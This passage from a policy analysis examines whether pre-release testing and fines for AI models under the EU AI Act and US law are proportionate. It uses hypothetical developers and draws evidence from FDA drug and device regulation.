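The producers argued that the ban would create a black market, that informing consumers would have been enough, and that their losses were excessive. They lost on all three points, because the Court overturns a policy choice of this kind only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The Court would probably be just as reluctant to overturn the AI Act's duty to evaluate models if a developer challenged it. The developer would have a better chance of getting a fine reduced, because the Court can replace the Commission's figure with its own.

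### A fair duty with an unfair penalty

The duty and the penalty have to pass the test separately. EU law required travellers to declare €10,000 or more in cash at the external border, which nobody seriously doubts was reasonable. But Agence Europe's *Hungarian fines on large undeclared sums of money* reports that Hungary fined people 60 per cent of any undeclared sum above €50,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-255/14* (2015) that this fine was disproportionate to a failure to declare, and that it could punish only that failure, not an unproven fraud.

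In 2018 the Court also ruled out fines of up to twice the undeclared amount, as Agence Europe's *Court clarifies level of sanction applicable in event of infringement* reports. But in 2023 it accepted a fine of 50 per cent of the customs duties that an importer had underpaid after giving incorrect information, according to PwC's *ECJ confirms customs fine corresponding to 50% of the shortfall*. The state stood to lose revenue from the importer's underpayment, whereas the traveller's failure to declare had not been shown to cost it anything.

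An honest mistake also counts in a company's favour. In *Grupa Warzywna Sp. z o.o. v Dyrektor Izby Administracji Skarbowej we Wrocławiu* (2021), the Court rejected a 20 per cent tax penalty because Polish law applied it even to a misjudgement that involved no fraud and no loss to the treasury.

Suppose Birch, the larger invented developer, notifies the Commission of a new model three weeks late but evaluates it fully before launch. The late notice resembles the traveller's missing declaration, and the maximum fine of €900 million would surely be excessive. Skipping the evaluation would be more serious, because the evaluation is what protects the public.

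Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties that are disproportionate to a criminal offence. AI Act fines are administrative, though judges sometimes treat a severe administrative fine as criminal. The general principle of proportionality applies whether or not a fine is treated as criminal.

### Which models, how deep and how long

A rule that selects models for assessment by training compute assumes that compute identifies the dangerous ones. The main objection is that the EU's threshold is out of date. A legislature may use a simple rule that is sometimes wrong, especially if companies can obtain an exemption by arguing that their models are not dangerous. But if most of the covered companies needed an exemption, a higher threshold or a short screening test would achieve the same protection with less burden.

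The case for a deep assessment is that testers with more access find more. A developer can object that handing over the model's weights exposes its most valuable asset to theft, and that officials could instead test the model over the internet, as customers do. How much access officials need depends on what they want to know. Customer access is enough to test whether the model refuses harmful requests, but may not be enough to measure what it could do without its safeguards.

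The AI Act applies proportionality unevenly. The procedure for high-risk systems includes a necessity test, since a notified body may ask for a system's weights only as a last resort. For general-purpose models, the European Commission requires only that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is closer to a suitability test. A developer could still invoke the general principle of proportionality and argue that less intrusive access would have been enough.

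A long wait before release is justified only if the last days of testing are still useful. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Birch's model has a flaw that would do €20 billion of damage, and testers have a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw on each day they look. The expected damage is €1 billion, so day n of testing prevents on average

0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05 × €1 billion.

That is €50 million on the first day. After day 18 it falls below the €20 million Birch loses each day, so a 30-day wait looks too long. But if three quarters of Birch's lost sales go to rivals, the loss to everyone combined is only €5 million a day, and testing is worthwhile for 45 days.

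Courts don't calculate like this, but a legislature choosing a waiting period could. However, nobody knows the real numbers, and the result depends on them. If the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent, for example, even the first day of testing isn't worth €20 million.

### Necessity when the risk is uncertain

EU law deals with such uncertainty through the precautionary principle. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of mad cow disease, before scientists knew how dangerous the disease was to people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban because EU institutions may act before the seriousness of a health risk is fully clear. In *Pfizer* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed on similar grounds, but added that officials cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk and need a scientific assessment, even if it leaves much unresolved.

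A developer might reply that catastrophic AI risk is hypothetical, since no model has yet caused a catastrophe. This is unconvincing for hacking, because models have already broken into other companies' systems. The argument is stronger for a complete loss of control over AI, where officials must rely on small incidents, experiments and expert judgement. Even there, a duty to test is much easier to justify than a ban, because testing produces the missing evidence.

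Another objection to precaution is that delaying a model also carries risk. The delayed model might have found the flaw through which criminals later attacked a hospital. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including regulation, since each carries some risk. The EU's weaker version permits action under uncertainty but does not always require it. Officials still have to compare the risk of releasing a model with the risk of holding it back.

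Precautionary measures should also change as the evidence does. The AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to report by August 2029, and every four years after that, on matters including the fines that countries have imposed and how many small firms have entered the market. AI can change a lot in four years, so the Commission's power to update the compute threshold earlier is important.

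### How large the fine may be

The AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". These requirements can conflict. Suppose Birch skips a 30-day evaluation, and later tests show that the model was safe. Only a fine of more than €667 million would have deterred Birch, but that looks disproportionate for a breach that harmed nobody.

The fine looks less disproportionate once Birch's profit is taken into account. The first €600 million only removes what Birch gained, so the real punishment is about €67 million. The seriousness of the breach should also depend on what Birch knew at launch, so the breach can be serious even if no harm followed.

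The text gives this reasoning some support. Article 99(7) lets an authority consider the financial benefit from a violation when it sets fines on AI systems. Article 101, on general-purpose models, doesn't mention profit, but it doesn't forbid the Commission to consider it either. The Court has accepted since 1983 that the Commission may raise competition fines when companies still find violations profitable.

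Fines are harder to keep proportionate when violations are hidden. Deterring Birch from leaving out an alarming test result would have taken a fine of more than €2 billion, because officials had only a 20 per cent chance of catching the omission. A company that paid this would in effect be paying for four others that escaped. With more frequent rechecks, the existing maximum fine would be enough, which suggests that a regulator should hire more examiners before it asks for larger fines. Rechecks also burden honest developers, but much less than a fine of that size would burden a company that had made an honest mistake.

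### A start-up with €10 million in turnover

Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, 3 per cent is €300,000, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or a year and a half of revenue.

If the same start-up broke the rules for high-risk systems, it would face a maximum of €300,000, because Article 99(6) caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The 2026 amendments extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-firm category, except for fines over prohibited uses of AI. The amendments did not change Article 101, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has "whichever is higher" for model providers of every size.

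This table assumes that each company's staff numbers and assets match its turnover.

| Annual turnover | Size | Maximum fine, high-risk system | Maximum fine, general-purpose model | Model fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | Small or medium | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
| €50 million | Small or medium | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €150 million | Small mid-cap | €4.5 million | €15 million | 10% |
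| €200 million | Larger | €15 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €30 billion (Birch) | Larger | €900 million | €900 million | 3% |

If the start-up built a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office could apply both ceilings. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ceilings in Article 99, including the lower ones for small firms, to the office's fines over AI systems.

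There is a reasonable argument for the higher ceiling. A developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous, and a start-up with rich investors may have far more money than its turnover suggests. Skipping outside testing was worth €32 million to Alder, the smaller invented developer, so a €300,000 fine would not deter it.

This argument works for a start-up that trains a systemic-risk model and conceals its dangers. It is much weaker for one whose modest model has incomplete documentation, but Article 101 covers both. A comparison with competition law is also unfavourable. The maximum fine there is 10 per cent of turnover, however low the turnover, so the start-up could be fined at most €1 million.

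A fine must be proportionate as well as within the ceiling. If the start-up had misunderstood a documentation rule, a fine near €15 million would be very unlikely to survive an appeal. But an investor deciding whether to fund the company can't be sure of that, and a small company may not be able to afford an appeal. Published guidelines with typical fines for typical breaches would help. A better ceiling for small developers might be a multiple of what they gained from the violation, which would be low for a paperwork error and high for a deliberate early launch.

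### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU revised its judgement of the right regulatory burden in 2026. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, and postponed those duties by 16 months for sensitive uses such as hiring and by a year for regulated products.

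The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to the authorities' own lateness. Technical standards were not ready, and many countries had not set up the bodies to supervise companies or designate assessors. Compliance was therefore more expensive than the legislature had expected. Under the proportionality test, the duty had become more burdensome than necessary, because a company with an agreed standard could achieve the same safety for less money.

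Several changes made the duties permanently lighter:

- All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality management system, which was previously only for the very smallest.
- A provider that decides its system is not high-risk still has to register it, but with less information.
- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
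- Machinery with AI inside moved mostly to separate machinery rules.

Although partly deregulatory, the Omnibus also banned AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent and gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems. It left the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models unchanged, so it had little effect on frontier developers.

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considers the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Both sides could be right about different parts of the law, so their opposing complaints don't show that the balance is right.

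Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought time. ACT, a trade association that had complained that the duties were disproportionate for small companies, is more positive in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). It found that the Omnibus dealt with several of its concerns but left gaps. The final text includes small mid-caps. The German AI industry association KIBV (2026) had argued for this because companies that have just grown past the small-firm limit still struggle with compliance and raising capital.

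Opponents of the delay object that it leaves the public less protected. Until December 2027, an employer can use a hiring tool that has not undergone a conformity assessment, although the European Parliament and Council present the changes as maintaining the level of protection.

Some systems will be exempt for much longer. If Alder puts its hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without an assessment, and the duties begin only if it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The exemption protects companies that have invested in a product, but it also rewards them for launching just before the deadline and then avoiding improvements.

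### American limits on costs and fines

American courts have no general proportionality test for economic regulation. They usually uphold a statute if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The closest equivalent applies before any court review, when an agency writes detailed rules under a statute. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, directs agencies to adopt a significant rule only if its benefits justify its costs, and a White House office reviews their calculations.

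When an agency can't estimate the benefits of a rule, it can work out how large they would have to be. Suppose a 30-day wait costs developers $600 million per model, or $12 billion a year for 20 models. If the aim is to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, the rule breaks even when it cuts the annual chance of one by 1.2 percentage points. If only a quarter of the developers' losses are losses to society, 0.3 points is enough. Officials would still have to judge whether the tests would achieve that reduction, but they would have a much clearer question to argue about.

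The main constitutional limit on penalties is the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "excessive fines". In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportional to his offence. The money was lawful, he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

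The word "grossly" makes this test more lenient than the European one. State laws on frontier models are unlikely to fail it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be easier to challenge as disproportionate, because its fine of at least $1 million a day applies to developers of every size. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would owe at least that amount after ten days, and a judge could not reduce the fine below the minimum to fit the circumstances.

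The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does, in the case of a small hotel business that owed daily fines totaling $841,200 for letting its workers' insurance lapse. The court's holding that ability to pay matters would help the start-up. But the court also held that judges should consider each day's fine separately, which would help the government because $1 million for a day of selling a dangerous model sounds much more reasonable than $365 million for a year.

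### Approval as a restraint on speech

An approval regime faces a further objection under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A rule that forbids people to publish something until an official agrees is called a prior restraint, and American courts nearly always strike one down. The argument against approval for AI models has three premises:

1. Releasing a model is a form of speech.
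2. An approval regime forbids that speech until officials consent.
3. The government can't justify the restraint.

The best precedent for the first premise comes from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was expression and the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became a firm precedent.

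Weights are a less natural example of speech than source code. Programmers read code to learn how something works, but nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech. The speech argument is weaker still if Birch keeps the weights private and sells access, since it then publishes no code.

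Birch could instead argue that the model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept this about a chatbot at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The question remains open, and the answer may depend on what officials examine. A standard for the political opinions a model expresses, like China's test for "core socialist values", would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States. The government could far more easily defend a test of whether the model can hack into a power station, because that test concerns what the model can do.

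The second premise is true by definition of an approval requirement, but not of a duty to test and report, which leaves the release decision to the developer. Whether the third is true depends partly on procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove that the ban was justified. If models counted as speech, a regime that let officials delay a release indefinitely would fail these conditions. A regime that let them delay it for at most 30 days unless they persuaded a judge would have a much better chance of meeting them. No court has yet had to decide the question.

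Reporting laws compel companies to speak, which raises a smaller First Amendment problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Courts more readily allow laws that require companies to disclose facts, such as a developer's test scores. A law that also made the developer publish an opinion on whether the remaining risk was acceptable would be easier to challenge.

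## What assessment before release costs innovation

A rule can be lawful and still do more harm than good, because courts overturn only rules whose harms far outweigh their benefits. To judge whether an assessment is worthwhile, a legislature needs to know what burden it imposes and what harm it prevents. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs before sale since 1938 and medical devices since 1976.

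### Four kinds of cost

Delay is usually the largest cost. A 30-day wait costs Birch, the larger hypothetical developer, €600 million. For Alder, the smaller one, a month of outside testing would have cost €42 million, including €40 million from delay.

Part of what a developer loses by waiting goes to its rivals, and it wouldn't lose that part if they had to wait too. Developers can also train the next model while officials test the current one, so waiting doesn't have to reduce the number of models they release. If testing took a month, customers would always be using models a month older than necessary, which is a smaller loss than never getting a useful product.

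Delay is worse for makers of medical devices than for AI developers because device patents run from the date of filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that a longer assessment therefore leaves fewer years of sales under patent. AI developers don't face this time limit, but a rival outside the law's reach could launch a better model while they wait.

The direct expense of testing is smaller. A draft federal bill offered CAISI $100 million a year, which is $5 million per model if it tests 20. Birch earns more than that in a day, but it would be half the annual revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales. Companies also worry about what assessors might reveal. The Washington Examiner quotes NetChoice, a technology trade group, saying the bill's audits could put trade secrets at risk.

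A company may also not know what will pass. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern, an economist who studied medical devices, separates uncertainty about the technology from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can greatly reduce uncertainty about the application by publishing clear instructions, but uncertainty about the technology shrinks only as people learn more about it.

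Finally, assessment can favour large, established companies, which spread the cost over more sales and know the procedure from earlier products. Secret reviews add to this advantage. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that American drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as regulation tightened.

### What buyers and careful developers gain

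The most obvious gain from assessment is fewer harmful releases, and its size depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch. Assessment can also help companies sell, because a hospital that can't judge new products may refuse to buy even an excellent one. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, by Grennan and Town, uses differences between European and American medical device rules to estimate how much testing serves patients best. They found that the market would shut down because of risk if regulatory testing provided no information. American requirements were close to the best level, and more testing before sale could have raised the benefits in the EU by 20 per cent.

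This doesn't apply to every product, since hundreds of millions of people adopted chatbots without any official test. It is more plausible for a bank or hospital that would have to answer for a model's mistakes.

A common standard also protects companies that test properly. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process* argues that without a regulator to judge drug trials, companies that ran cheap, poor trials would outcompete those that ran expensive, good ones, because doctors and patients couldn't easily tell the difference. Careful AI developers have the same problem, but a regulator can help them only if it can tell good tests from poor ones, which is harder for AI than for drugs.

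### American drugs after 1962

The 1962 law that followed the thalidomide disaster made FDA approval compulsory, required companies to prove that a new drug worked, and gave the agency control over human trials. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) estimated what these changes cost patients.

Peltzman counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. But the number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. To allow for this, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, and it tracked the earlier fall closely. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year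 after 1962 if the law had not changed, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

Peltzman found little evidence that the lost drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that if new drugs didn't work, doctors who had believed exaggerated advertising would stop prescribing them once they saw the results. But drugs introduced just before the law had the same average market share four years after launch as they had after one year, and their relative price had fallen only slightly. He estimated that patients wasted $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the drugs' first year, while patients received benefits worth $43 million more than they paid. Overall, he estimated that the law cost consumers $330 million to $400 million for each year's missing drugs, roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

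These findings met a hostile reception at Senate hearings in 1973. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 essay by Seidman, describes the main objections. The FDA said the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the FDA's criteria were highly subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a statistically significant change.

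Senators also objected that sales don't show a drug's medical value, since doctors often prescribe badly. This objection matters more because Peltzman's estimate of the benefits rests on what doctors chose. He had tried to answer it by checking lists of drugs that experts had approved for public-assistance patients. The California list included 43 per cent of the drugs from 1946 to 1962 but only 29 per cent of those from 1964 to 1970, and the Illinois list showed no significant difference between the two periods. If the law had mainly removed useless drugs, the lists should have included a larger share of the later ones.

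The article left out drug safety, which is the benefit most relevant to AI. The thalidomide disaster might also have made companies more cautious whatever the law required. Britain had the same scare but looser rules, so comparing the two countries helps separate the law's effect from the scare's. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. The pharmacologist William Wardell examined individual drugs and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost from side effects. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and that an official who could block them thought the market already had enough drugs.

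The evidence that the 1962 law reduced innovation is therefore fairly strong, but exactly how much patients lost is much less certain. Neither figure applies directly to AI. Much of the law's burden came from proving that drugs worked, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities doesn't require Birch to prove that its model is useful.

### Faster review under user fees

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more examiners, in return for meeting review deadlines. The economists Philipson and Sun estimated that faster review was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, while any reduction in safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even with the smallest gain and the largest loss, the net benefit would be $1.4 billion.

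The deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then more often had safety problems later. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials had cut short their final discussions, including those about how to warn doctors of risks.

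An earlier study by Carpenter and two other researchers found that 14 per cent of 97 drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA answered with its own figures, in which the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Difficult cases may take until the deadline anyway, so part of the difference could come from the drugs themselves. Carpenter conceded that nobody could show, for any single drug, that two more months would have helped.

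For AI, this favours hiring more examiners over simply ordering the existing ones to finish sooner. Under a strict 30-day limit, officials would probably make many decisions just before the deadline. They could instead get a short extension when they can name a specific danger they haven't finished testing for. That would keep most reviews quick without rushing the hardest ones.

### The first maker of a new device

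AI developers often release products with no close predecessor, so the experience of medical pioneers is especially relevant. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied US approval times for high-risk medical devices. Its data covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

The first company in a category waited 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer than those that followed. Stern estimated that such a delay costs upwards of 7 per cent of the total spent on bringing a device to market. *Study*, a Fierce Biotech news report on an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures as $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million.

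Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a technology was, and that they fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. Much of the pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from working out what the application should contain, rather than from examiners having more to learn. Officials could reduce that delay by publishing a model report and a list of required tests, without making the tests any easier.

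Small companies were also less likely to introduce a new kind of device. Fierce Biotech reports that private firms with revenue below $500 million made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but 7 per cent of the first of their kind. This is consistent with assessment being a heavier burden on companies with little cash, though they may also have lacked money for the research.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) tracked established types of device before and after the FDA moved them into a less strict category, and compared them with similar types that it had not moved. The strictest procedure, which requires clinical trials, cost companies $75 million on average. The intermediate procedure cost $24 million and delayed a device by ten months.

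When the FDA moved a device type from the strictest category to the intermediate one, patent filings rose by 200 per cent relative to the comparison group, and ten times as many new companies entered. Serious injuries and deaths didn't rise significantly. After a move from the intermediate category to the loosest, harmful incidents fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because FDA clearance no longer protected them from lawsuits. Safety improved most at large firms, which couldn't escape a big claim through bankruptcy.

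Rogers studied only devices whose risks were already known from years of use, so these results don't support dropping assessment for frontier models. They support relaxing the duty later, once many models have similar abilities and people understand their dangers. A compute threshold that never rises would prevent this.

### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

Carpenter also considered AI directly. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier models badly, for four reasons:

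- A drug is a fixed substance, but developers keep changing a model, and other companies build it into their own products, so it is harder to say what the authority has approved.
- People don't know enough about many of the possible harms to give them meaningful probabilities.
- The risks may spread from one system or user to others.
- Several companies may share responsibility for training, adapting and deploying a model.

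A clinical trial also works partly because most side effects appear in the person who takes the drug, so researchers can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. A trial like this can't measure how often a model will help someone attack a power station, because attackers won't volunteer for it and their victims may never have used the model.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They expect regulators to learn from lighter AI rules and better evaluations, which could remove some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable. It proposes a scheme for approving frontier AI and calls for it to be seriously considered, but also lists measures that governments should pursue first. It notes that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have a defined medical purpose, which makes them much easier to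 test than a general model.

Both positions treat better tests as preparation for approval, so a government could start by requiring testing and reporting, then add a power to block releases once it knew what a failed test meant.

### Weighing false clearance against false block

An authority can let a dangerous model through (false clearance) or hold back a safe one (false block). Officials have a strong political reason to fear false clearance more. In the 1970s, the head of the FDA said he could find no congressional hearing in the agency's history about its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were so frequent that his staff hadn't tried to count them. Patients harmed by the lack of a drug often don't know that it could have existed.

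The imbalance may be smaller for AI, because a company with a finished model can complain publicly, and customers noticed immediately when Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days. But a start-up that never trained a model because its investors feared the review will still go unnoticed.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weigh the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one, and look for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. The usual standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. In the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculate that the best figure is 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer. A higher figure suits a fatal illness with no treatment because missing a good drug harms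 those patients far more than trying a bad one.

This result depends on how severe the disease is. The equivalent for AI is how much people lose by waiting. If Birch's new model writes slightly better emails than its last one, customers lose little while it undergoes a strict test. The case for quick release is stronger for a model that finds security flaws during a wave of attacks, perhaps with hospitals getting it first. However, a cancer patient accepts a risk to themselves, while an AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it, which is a reason to give false clearance more weight than the drug calculation does.

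The balance also depends on whether an authority can correct a mistake. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, study an activity that companies can test before introducing it, learn more about afterwards, and withdraw if enough bad news arrives. They conclude that wherever regulators use approval, it should be lenient. They would also bar lawsuits over activities with large benefits to outsiders, because the threat of liability would discourage too many such activities, and allow lawsuits where those benefits are small.

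The leniency makes sense if withdrawal works, as it can for a model that customers reach over the internet and whose failures are visible and limited. It doesn't make sense for a model whose weights anybody can download, or one whose first serious failure could kill thousands. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) examine when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision about an activity that is costly to undo. Such a promise might encourage investment in a factory, but it would be reckless for a model whose abilities people are still discovering.

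João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles apply a similar analysis to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They find that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough on its own. If tests are cheap and reveal harm to outsiders, combining them with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. The result depends on both conditions, and current tests may miss the dangers that would bankrupt a developer.

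Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model adoption across the whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also from 2023. In their model, society gradually learns whether a technology is dangerous, and some industries can't go back to the old one after a disaster. It is then best to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it may even be best to adopt a more powerful technology more slowly. The result depends on adoption being hard to reverse. It supports limiting early use in hospitals or power grids more directly than it supports a one-month wait for every model, since a month may be too short to learn much about risks that appear only in use.

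### When a 30-day wait is worth its cost

Suppose Birch must wait 30 days while testers examine its new model. The wait is worthwhile for society if

s × d × H > W + (1 − s) × f × B.

Here s is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that testers catch the danger, and H is the harm they would prevent. W is the loss from the wait, f is the chance that testers wrongly block a safe model, and B is the loss from that mistake.

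Birch's rivals pick up three quarters of its €600 million in lost sales, leaving a loss of €150 million. Customers lose another €100 million by using older models for a month, so W is €250 million. Testers have a 79 per cent chance of catching a danger in 30 days, and a dangerous model would cause €20 billion of damage. The testers also wrongly block 4 per cent of safe models, at a cost of €2 billion each time.

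If 5 per cent of models are dangerous, the tests prevent €790 million of expected harm and cost €326 million, so the wait is worthwhile. If only 1 per cent are dangerous, the tests prevent €158 million of expected harm and cost €329 million. The tests break even when about 2.1 per cent of models, or one in 48, are dangerous.

Better staffing can affect whether the review is worthwhile as much as a more dangerous model would. If three times as many testers did the same work in 10 days, W would fall to about €83 million. Ignoring their pay, the review would be worthwhile if one model in 97 were dangerous. But if monitoring after release would have prevented half the damage anyway, the 30-day wait would break even only if about one model in 24 were dangerous.

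Birch would prefer to skip the wait in every one of these cases, so its opposition doesn't show that the rule is wasteful.

### What AI rules have cost so far

The best-known estimates of what the EU's AI Act would cost come from 2021, when the proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation gets some of its funding from technology companies, predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent.

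Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's supporting study, replied that this prediction misused their figures by treating the cost for a company that did none of the required work already as the normal cost for every company. That criticism seems right, since a careful company would test its product and keep records without a law. But the Commission was estimating the cost of its own proposal, and it assumed that companies would have technical standards to follow, which arrived late.

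In November 2025 the Commission said that its package of changes to digital rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package covered data and cookie rules as well as AI, so this figure does not measure the cost of assessing models. Lower administrative costs are also weak evidence of how much more a company will invest.

It is too early to measure the Act's effect on investment or the number of new companies. The duties for high-risk systems haven't begun, and the Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months. A decline in European investment could also reflect expensive energy, scarce capital or customers' preference for American models. Researchers could learn more by comparing hiring tools, which will need an assessment, with similar business software that won't.

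Other fields show how easily people can rely on expected harm instead of measured harm. Until 2026, the case that Europe's medical device rules reduce innovation relied largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. The review cites two advances on that evidence, an economic model whose estimates depend on the figures chosen for it and a survey of manufacturers. Neither is as convincing as Rogers's comparison of devices before and after a change in the rules.

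China's fast-growing register of generative AI services suggests that services can enter the market quickly even when assessment is compulsory, though they might have entered faster without it.

### Late releases in Europe

Companies have released several AI products late in Europe. The best-documented delays mostly involved laws other than the AI Act, although critics often cite such delays against the Act.

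| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main legal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Competition law |
| Mythos 5, for the EU's cybersecurity agency | June 2026 | By September 2026 | Partly American export controls |

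Ireland's privacy regulator had asked Google for more information about Bard, and it asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. The Apple case is unusually informative because European Mac owners could use the same features months before iPhone owners could. The Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, so neither the AI Act nor a shortage of translations can explain the difference.

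Meta's licence for Llama 4, a model with downloadable weights released in April 2025, doesn't let companies based in the EU use the weights directly. Meta had earlier withheld similar models from Europe, blaming its "unpredictable" regulation. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's main complaint was about privacy rules for training data, not the AI Act.

All these products except Mythos 5 appeared before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, so the developers of the others were not waiting to complete an assessment the Act required. If anything, the Act encouraged early release, because models already on the market by that date got two more years to comply. Fear of future duties may have influenced a company's plans, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the privacy disputes already under way.

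The Act could cause delays from now on if developers need longer to test their models or expect a dispute with the Commission. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, reached Europe a few weeks after its American launch in July 2025, and the company gave no detailed legal reason. Researchers could attribute such a gap to assessment only if they knew when the developer finished its tests and what it was still waiting for. Regulators could require developers to include that information in the model report, which would also show whether a safety problem or paperwork had caused the delay.
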